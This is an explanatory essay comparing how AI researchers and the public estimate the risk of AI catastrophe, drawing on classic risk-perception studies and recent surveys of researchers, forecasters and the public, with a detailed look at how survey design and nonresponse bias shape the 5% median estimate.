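# Why AI insiders may rate catastrophe risk higher than technology experts historically did

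## Experts, the public and the usual gap in perceived risk

One of the best-known findings in research on risk perception is that people with technical expertise tend to see less danger in a technology than the general public does. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues noted that during the controversies over nuclear energy and food biotechnology, in both Europe and the United States, scientists in most cases perceived lower risks than either the public or the journalists covering them.

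People who work closely with a technology have usually been less worried about it than others, but artificial intelligence (AI) seems to be an exception. Many people who build or research AI professionally (AI insiders) give a probability of several percent or more to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The median answer in one large survey of AI researchers was 5%. Insiders include published researchers, staff of the frontier laboratories that train the most capable models, and safety specialists, and these groups may disagree with one another. How puzzling the exception is depends on how solid the older finding about experts is, and that finding is less solid than its reputation suggests.

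### Probabilities, averages and worst cases

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the chance of one from past frequencies. A figure like 5% is a subjective probability, a measure of how confident a person is that something will occur. It can be read as betting odds, so someone who says 5% should regard odds of 19 to 1 against as fair. Nobody could collect on a winning bet on extinction, so researchers test people's probabilities on other questions. A person is well calibrated if about 90% of the things they give a 90% chance turn out to be true.

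People who are very sure of their judgments about risk are wrong more often than they expect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people said which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. Experts can be just as overconfident when they have to go beyond their data. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it.

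The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave a mean of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many die. Their mean estimate was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000 cases.

In risk-benefit analysis, "risk" means the expected number of deaths. The analyst multiplies the probability of each possible accident by the deaths it would cause, then adds up the results. The worst accident can add very little to this total if it is improbable enough. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson quotes an example from the nuclear debate in which a reactor meltdown kills 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year (one reactor running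 for one year). That comes to 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year, only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents.

Someone who thinks in averages will give those 50,000 deaths little weight, while someone who asks how bad things could get will focus on little else. This matters for any comparison between AI and older technologies, because most of the older studies asked people to rate a technology's overall risk, whereas the 5% figure is the probability of the worst outcome alone. A researcher can think AI will most likely turn out very well and still give extinction a 5% probability.

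### The 30-hazard study

The idea that experts see less risk than the public owes much to the psychometric paradigm, a research tradition that measures perceived risk by having people rate hazards on numerical scales. Its classic study is Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Rating the Risks* (1979), which covered 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, swimming, vaccinations and nuclear power. Three lay groups and 15 experts took part. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organisation), students, and members of the Active Club, a club of business and professional people. The experts worked in risk assessment and came from various fields. Participants ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so an item scored at 200 was judged twenty times as risky.

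The psychologists found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items and correlated them with the risk ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rose exactly in line with deaths, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship.

| Group | Rank of nuclear power (1 = most risky of 30) | Correlation of perceived risk with annual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 0.62 |
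| Students | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 20 | 0.92 |

Even in the studies that made the expert-lay gap famous, experts rated some risks higher than the public did. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts treated "risk" as roughly synonymous with annual deaths. They therefore rated nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as less risky than lay people did, but electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as more risky. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports a similar split among radiation specialists, most of whom rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, and medical X-rays and radon gas as more risky.

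A high correlation between experts' judgments and the death estimates is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The estimates for handguns and commercial aviation came from counts of known victims. Those for nuclear power came from experts' uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood, so an expert who agrees with them is partly agreeing with other experts.

The lay groups were responding partly to the number of deaths they expected in a disastrous year. The psychologists asked people how many times more deaths such a year would bring than an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a large US government assessment published in 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths,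 with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year for 100 reactors. That averages less than two thousandths of a death per year, so an expert who judges risk by average deaths can disregard such an accident if the odds are right. However, Slovic and colleagues cite a later official review whose members were "certain" that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its error bands but could not say by how much.

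Disaster potential accounted for much or all of the mismatch over nuclear power, but few of the other hazards could produce a disaster. All four groups therefore also rated the 30 items on nine qualities, such as whether the risk is voluntary, delayed or controllable. These ratings tended to rise and fall together, and factor analysis, a statistical method for summarizing correlated scales with a few dimensions, reduced the nine to two, which later work called "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on dread if people fear it deeply and see it as uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. It scores high on the unknown dimension if it is new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power was rated at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality.

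Dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the ratings of the League members and students almost perfectly, with a multiple correlation of 0.95. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' ratings. Yet the experts had described the hazards much as everyone else did. They too saw nuclear power as dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but they did not count this when they judged how risky it was. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what should count as risk. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that whoever controls the definition of risk controls which solution looks rational. He also thinks values shape scientists' judgments, particularly when they are working at the limits of their expertise.

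### How general is the gap?

Fifteen people is a small sample for a claim about experts in general. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, criticised the group as too mixed and pointed out that no other study had checked whether experts judge the size of risks more accurately than lay people. They tested this by asking insurance underwriters and university students directly about the frequency of causes of death. The underwriters did only slightly better, and both groups overestimated the chance of dying from the listed conditions.

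*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine existing empirical studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or better. Any differences in the ratings might not have come from expertise, because the experts also differed from the public in other ways. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) explains that the expert groups probably contained more men, had more education and felt more closely connected to the issues, and that men and women tend to rate risks differently whatever their profession. None of the nine studies matched its groups on such characteristics. In a later comparison of views on the millennium bug (the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000), 93% of the computer experts were men, against 63% of the lay group, and 88% were highly educated, against 41%.

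Experts still rated some risks lower than novices did when one study compared groups with similar backgrounds. Thomson and colleagues studied 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. The pilots had flown 2,412 hours on average and the trainees 55. Both groups rated the risk of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The trainees gave significantly higher ratings for five of them, including electrical failure (50 against 30) and a lightning strike (69 against 49). The pilots' ratings also followed the real frequencies more closely. The match was imperfect because the pilots were about eleven years older, and the more nervous pilots may have left during ten years of flying. But the pilots also had unusually good feedback, since an investigating committee reported on each accident and every unit received the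 report. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that expert probabilities are commonly invalid where relevant data and feedback are lacking.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) that experts perceive about the same level of risk as the public, except when they are responsible for managing the risk themselves, in which case they judge it to be drastically smaller. He also doubts that dread and novelty explain much, and had written in *Risk Perception* (1998) that most theories account for only a low or modest share of the differences in perceived risk. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.95 in the 1979 study, because that study correlated group averages across very different hazards, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between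 individuals. A theory can therefore explain why the average person fears nuclear power more than power mowers without explaining why some people fear nuclear power more than others do.

If Sjöberg is right about responsibility, staff at frontier AI laboratories should be the least worried people of all, because they are responsible for managing the risk they are rating. That would make AI an even odder case than the general gap between experts and the public suggests.

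A large survey on nuclear waste shows both the gap in perceived risk and why it is hard to attribute that gap to expertise. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey of five groups in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with extensive nuclear facilities. The scientists were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in fields from physics to medicine, so most were not nuclear specialists. The table gives the percentage of each group who saw "extreme risk" or "a lot of risk" at each stage.

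| Group (number of respondents) | Producing nuclear energy | Temporary storage | Transport | Permanent storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group members (947) | 69 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| General public (1,098) | 52 | 59 | 65 | 56 |
| Business association members (821) | 29 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| State legislators (98) | 28 | 36 | 27 | 27 |
| Scientists (1,011) | 26 | 31 | 28 | 25 |

The scientists were about half as likely as the public to see serious risk. Legislators were very close to the scientists, and business people were only a little further away, though neither group had special technical knowledge. Part of the scientists' lower concern may therefore come from something all three groups share, perhaps social position or confidence in institutions. Some of the gap with the public could also be due to the survey method, since the public answered by telephone and the other groups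 by post.

### Scientists who worried more, or disagreed with each other

The 1,011 scientists also disagreed among themselves. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, analysed what appears to be the same sample and found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of discipline, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. A survey that drew its experts only from university biology departments would have found a smaller gap than one that drew them from private laboratories, so readers have good reason to ask which experts a survey included.

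In nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, scientists were more worried than the public about their own field. In the summer of 2007, Scheufele and colleagues put identically worded questions to 1,015 US adults and 363 highly cited US nanotechnology researchers. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007), 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public thought that new forms of pollution might emerge, while more than 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about human health. Scheufele and colleagues suggest that scientists had been following a debate about the lack of safety research and that campaign groups had been lobbying regulators, but that neither the debate nor the lobbying had attracted much public attention.

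This is only a limited precedent for AI. On the other five risks in the survey, the public worried more than the scientists did, as is usual. Those five included the most dramatic risks on the list, such as an arms race, use by terrorists and self-replicating robots. The nanotechnologists worried more than the public about toxic material, an ordinary kind of harm that scientists already knew how to study. AI insiders, by contrast, are alarmed about dramatic risks. The scientists who warned about atomic weapons or recombinant DNA are a closer parallel.

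### Candidate explanations

People have offered several explanations for the insiders' alarm, and more than one could be true. The high figures may partly reflect how the survey questions were worded or who chose to answer. Advanced AI also lacks the long record of operation and accidents from which engineers estimate failure rates, so its experts have little to anchor them to a low number. Insiders may know something, from unreleased systems or long technical experience, that would also alarm outsiders. Selection could produce alarmed experts without any new knowledge, if people entered the field or stayed in it because they already feared AI. Social contagion could spread the belief among colleagues through influence and deference, without new evidence. Some critics suspect hype, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Insiders' fears may also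 reflect their cultural outlook, the general ideas about nature, society and technology that shape what people fear.

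## Are AI insiders more alarmed than the public?

All of these explanations assume that AI insiders are unusually alarmed. Whether they are more alarmed than the general public depends on which insiders a survey covers and how it measures alarm. Researchers have asked people whether AI will do more good than harm, which danger worries them most, how likely a large AI accident is, and how likely an existential catastrophe is. Insiders are much less worried than the public that AI will do more harm than good, as the older research would predict, but they think a large accident is more likely. The best-known figures for existential catastrophe are in different units for the two groups, and there is no sound way to convert between them.

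### The balance of benefit and harm

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what its University College London team believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 randomly selected people who had recently published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. About 77% of them worked in universities or research organisations, and the sample included social scientists who study AI, so the results represent published researchers much better than frontier-laboratory staff.

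Only 9% of these researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 87% thought that the benefits were at least as great as the risks. In a 2023 survey of the public by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 28% thought that the risks were greater and 57% that the benefits were at least as great. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from only one, but the UCL team found no substantial differences between its UK respondents and the rest.

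The two groups seem to differ more about benefits than about harms. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, against 36% of the UK public. But when both groups picked harms from a list, they put the same three at the top: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They may still disagree about how large those harms are. Even so, the gap between 9% and 28% may be largely due to researchers expecting more good to come of AI, while fearing much the same things as the public.

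Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), whose results O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, looked at perceived risks and perceived benefits separately. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, compared them with the public, and used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into types by the pattern of their answers. The table shows the percentage of each group in each type.

| Type | AI scientists | Public |
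|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (sees high risks and high benefits) | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Ambiguous | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Positive | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Sceptical | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 3.1 |

Scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be positive about AI, which fits the UCL result. But they were also about twice as likely to be ambivalent, and this was the most common type among them. An ambivalent scientist might well tell a pollster that the benefits outweigh the risks, and so be counted as unworried despite seeing high risks. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts and the public, which O'Donovan and colleagues also describe, the experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation.

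Philipp Brauner and colleagues came closest to directly comparing how experts and the public view catastrophic outcomes, because both groups rated the same scenarios on the same scales. Petrova (2026) describes the study in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. In early 2023, 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, and 1,110 members of the German public each rated a random selection from 71 scenarios, which ranged from AI tutoring students to machines destroying humanity. Both groups rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and how beneficial it would be, and how they felt about it overall.

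On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more beneficial. Benefits influenced the experts' overall judgments about three times as strongly as risks did, while risks had much more influence on the public's judgments. The public was also deeply concerned about existential threats and a total loss of human control, which the experts considered highly unlikely.

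That is compatible with the 5% figure, even though it seems to contradict the idea that insiders are alarmed, because an event with a 5% probability is still unlikely. The scenarios also covered only ten years, and someone who gives extinction 5% may be thinking of a much longer period. Petrova notes that participants judged the scenarios in passing, so their ratings captured immediate emotional reactions more than considered forecasts. The data also date from early 2023, when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

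### The worry that comes first

The UCL team also asked the researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by topic. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%) were all at least twice as common. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, presents this as a correction to media hype in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

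Several related topics could reasonably be included. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act on human values and stay under human control, worried 4.0%. Advanced AI in general was named by 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety by 1.6%, and human disempowerment by 1.0%. Adding these to the 3.4% gives 12%, though the true share is probably lower because the coders could put one answer under up to three topics. But some people who wrote about malicious use may have had mass killing in mind. Karanam found that few of those who worried about misuse described a specific case, so "bad actors" might mean anyone from spammers to makers of biological weapons. Even so, most researchers clearly did not put runaway AI first.

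A researcher can name another worry first and still give extinction a 5% probability. People answering the question rank their worries, and the ranking depends on how soon and how certain a harm is as well as how bad it would be. Someone who is almost sure that AI will fill politics with false information, and who gives extinction a 5% chance, may answer "misinformation". Someone who gives extinction only a 1% chance might still name it first because nothing else would be as bad.

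Researchers who are optimistic about AI can also rate the risk of disaster highly. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports that 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

The low share is still hard to reconcile with the 5% figure if that figure is taken at face value. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation or job losses could plausibly cause. An AI researcher who believed the 5% and judged risk by expected deaths, as the experts in the 30-hazard study did, would have to name extinction first. Perhaps most AI researchers do not worry in proportion to expected deaths, or perhaps they have little confidence in the 5% because they gave it in answer to a question they would not have raised themselves.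 The surveys also had different samples, so some of the discrepancy may arise because one sample included more people who feared extinction.

Among the UCL respondents, 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. They were less likely to worry most about hype (2%, compared with 10%). About half of all respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, but Tech Brew (2025) explains it as a system that can match or beat humans at most tasks. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, although those who favoured speed were not necessarily the same individuals who worried most about existential risk. Among all respondents, Tech Brew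 reports, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour.

Respondents' employers made less difference. Similar shares of academic and industry researchers named existential risk, although those in industry were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. Barke and Jenkins-Smith similarly found less concern among scientists in private laboratories. This comparison only weakly tests Sjöberg's idea that people responsible for a risk play it down, because most firms that employ AI researchers do not train frontier models, and the UCL team did not report results for frontier-laboratory staff separately.

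### The probability of a large accident

Forecasts of specific accidents are easier to check against events than attitudes and worries are. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects such forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

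The public was the least worried of the three groups, although it is usually more worried than experts are. The comparison is also unusually direct, because everyone answered the same question with a number.

A constant 4% chance each year adds up to about 64% over 25 years, which is close to the experts' median. The public's 35% corresponds to about 1.7% a year. The experts also gave even odds that the event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. A constant yearly risk would produce roughly that timing, so the typical expert's answers do not imply that such accidents will become much more likely from one decade to the next.

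But this event is far from extinction. Accidents involving trains, ships, aircraft and dams have all killed 50 people at once. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Someone could give 62% without believing that AI will ever escape human control, simply because they expect people to hand important systems over to AI in the next 25 years and some of those systems to fail badly.

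The superforecasters' answer was further from the public's than the experts' 62% was, which also makes it doubtful that the experts' figure is peculiar to AI insiders. Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy on other questions and need not work in AI. If the experts' figure came only from a culture of alarm within the profession, the superforecasters' answer should have been closer to the public's. One possible reason both groups differ from the public is that they are more used to working out how small yearly risks add up.

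The panel also considered a far larger disaster, in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or beat the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives their median probabilities.

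| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' alarm thus depends heavily on how capable they expect AI to become. An expert who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. Two experts who agreed on how dangerous each kind of AI would be could still give very different overall figures if they disagreed about the pace of progress. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

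The experts thought AI stood out among global dangers. Assuming rapid progress, they gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

These estimates are of the same order as the 5% that AI researchers gave for existential catastrophe, but the two events are different. Humanity might recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of people, and AI could permanently take power from humanity while killing far fewer. Forecasting Research's main published results for the 10% question include only expert medians. They are good evidence that the experts take mass death from AI seriously, but they don't show whether the public takes it more or less seriously.

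### What the public means by "risk"

In opinion polls, Americans can look far more frightened than any group of experts. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 US adults said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. In a US poll published in September 2026, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

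The polls used different wording. Harming people is a much lower bar than destroying humanity, and worrying that something will happen is different from thinking it likely. A poll can also find strong support for caution without measuring anyone's estimate of the danger. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A person could hold both views and still put the probability of extinction at one in a thousand.

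The two-thirds of Americans who see a moderate risk and the researchers' 5% don't show that the public is many times more alarmed. Two-thirds is a share of people, whereas 5% is a median probability, the middle answer when researchers' estimates are ranked from lowest to highest. Suppose everyone in one group gives extinction a 3% chance and calls that a moderate risk, while everyone in another group gives it 5% and calls that a low risk. A poll would find that 100% of the first group and nobody in the second saw a moderate risk, even though the second group gave the higher probability.

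Turning the share into a probability requires knowing the lowest probability that people would call a moderate risk. Suppose for simplicity that everyone uses the same threshold, *t*. If two-thirds of people give a probability of at least *t*, then the middle person does too, so the public's median is at least *t* but could be any amount higher. The median American could therefore be well below the researchers' 5% if *t* is 1%, but is far above it if *t* is 20%.

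In Grace and colleagues' survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If Americans call a risk moderate only when it reaches 10%, the public is more alarmed, since two-thirds of Americans but at most about half of the researchers see a moderate risk. If 5% is enough, at least half of the researchers see a moderate risk too, because their median was 5%, and the gap may be small or absent. The two groups may also use "moderate" differently, which would make this comparison unreliable.

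The public's own answers suggest that phrases like "somewhat likely" should not be read as probabilities. The public in LEAP gave only a 35% chance to an AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, which would be odd if most Americans literally expected AI to destroy humanity. The samples were different, and some people may expect humanity to end after 2050, but it seems more natural to read "somewhat likely" as an expression of unease. People can feel that unease and still view the products favourably. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles.

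The timing of the September polls is also a problem, because they appeared after a series of warnings from inside the industry that may have raised public alarm. In one, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). If such warnings did alarm the public, there could be a small gap between insiders and the public even if insiders are more alarmed than people would be without the warnings.

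The table brings the comparisons together.

| Group compared with the public | Measure | Insiders / public | Who is more alarmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published researchers (UCL) | Risks outweigh benefits | 9% / 28% | Public |
| Academic experts (Brauner) | Average perceived risk of 71 scenarios | Lower / higher | Public |
| Published researchers (UCL) | Existential risk is the main worry | 3.4% / no matching figure | Unknown |
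| LEAP experts | Median chance of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% / 35% | Experts |
| LEAP experts | Median chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) / no matching figure | Unknown |
| Published researchers (Grace) | Existential catastrophe | Median of 5% / two-thirds see a moderate risk | Not comparable |

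## How survey design shapes the estimates

The median estimate of 5% for existential catastrophe comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. If that figure mostly reflects who chose to answer and how the questions were worded, AI insiders may be much less alarmed than they seem.

### The AI Impacts survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The team had first tested the invitation on two small groups, only one of which was offered $50. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation for the survey, which took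 about 16 minutes.

Most questions went to a random part of the sample, which kept the survey short and let the team compare wordings. The team told all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person also got one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The paper's preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), also gives the exact means.

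| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, as one of five that add up to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

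The median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% in the second row summarize the same 1,321 answers. A few very high answers can pull up the mean without changing the median. For example, if five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16%. In the real data, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the respondents gave 19% or more. Quoting 16% as the view of AI researchers therefore gives a number that most of them would consider too high, but quoting only 5% leaves out a large and very worried minority.

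The median was 5% in both universities and industry. It was also 5% among people who took their first degree in North America or Europe, but 10% among those who took it in Asia. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%. Seniority made little difference. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those whose work had more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field.

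The researchers gave these answers three years ago, when ChatGPT had been available for less than a year and none of the systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. The team ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still lists the newer results as "coming soon", even though it dates from after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025.

It is hard to guess which way newer answers would move. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about it. The date by which they gave even odds to high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, while their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% and the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

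### Skipped questions and unanswered invitations

A survey has nonresponse bias if the people who answer hold different opinions from those who do not. Researchers who find the idea of extinction by AI absurd could have skipped the questions about it or ignored the invitation.

Skipped questions are not a serious problem here. Only 655 of 2,778 people answered the version of the extinction question about the next 100 years, largely because the team put it to only about a quarter of the sample. About 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions, and 95% reached the end of the survey. AI Impacts calculated that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

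Unanswered invitations matter more, because 85% of the people invited did not respond. Suppose that 40% of respondents give existential catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and that people with this view are *r* times as likely as others to answer the invitation. If *t* is the true share of such people among everyone invited, their share among respondents is *rt* / (*rt* + 1 − *t*). Setting this equal to 0.4 and solving for *t* gives

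*t* = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*r*)

The table shows the result for three values of *r*, along with the response rate each group would need for the overall rate to be 15%.

| *r* | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of everyone else | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 19.5% | 13% | 31% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 18% |

If researchers who give existential catastrophe at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to answer as their colleagues, correcting for this would more than halve their share, but they would still make up nearly one researcher in five. The share also has a minimum, however strong the response bias. If 15% of the people invited responded and 40% of those gave at least a 10% chance, then 6% of everyone invited gave that answer, whatever the others think.

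The median is more sensitive to response bias. Since 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the true median would be below 5% if those people were only about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. A bias of that size would be easy to miss, though the true median might not be much lower, perhaps 2% or 3%.

Some groups differed in their willingness to respond by about that much. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among nonrespondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. These imbalances probably had little effect on the estimate, because industry and academic researchers gave the same median, and women, who generally expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, were only about a tenth of each group. People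 in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents educated there gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their underrepresentation would raise the estimate.

The bias would be more damaging if people's opinions directly affected whether they answered, and nobody can look up the opinions of those who did not. The survey team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything, and AI Impacts thinks many of them left before the first mention of extinction, on the third page. The invitation did name the organisers and link to earlier surveys, so some people could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. When the team varied the logos and affiliations in its 2022 invitations, the response rate hardly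 changed, but this was not a careful experiment.

The best evidence against a large selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as the overall median. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because they are worried about it, so committed worriers cannot be the reason the overall median is 5%.

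Unworried people may still have stayed away. A researcher who thinks speculation about superhuman machines is a waste of time may ignore any survey about the future of AI, however neutral the invitation. If so, even the respondents who had thought little about the subject could be more uneasy than similar colleagues who didn't respond. AI Impacts doubts that many people decline for such reasons, but it has little evidence. In 2024 it invited people who did not want to take part to say why. Twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

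These effects of survey design are separate from any tendency of worried people to go into AI research, which would change the profession's actual views as well as the survey results.

### The dispute with the UCL team

Few respondents to the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their main worry. AI Impacts and the UCL team have criticised each other's methods. AI Impacts gives the UCL survey's response rate as 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey, while the UCL team gives it as 7.6%. Both figures for the UCL survey are correct, because 7.6% is the share of invited people who started it and about 4% is the share whose answers the team analysed.

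| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 (working addresses only) | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts did better at every stage, by a factor of two to four. It also objects that the UCL team left out 20% of its completed surveys. The UCL team kept only those in which the respondent had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

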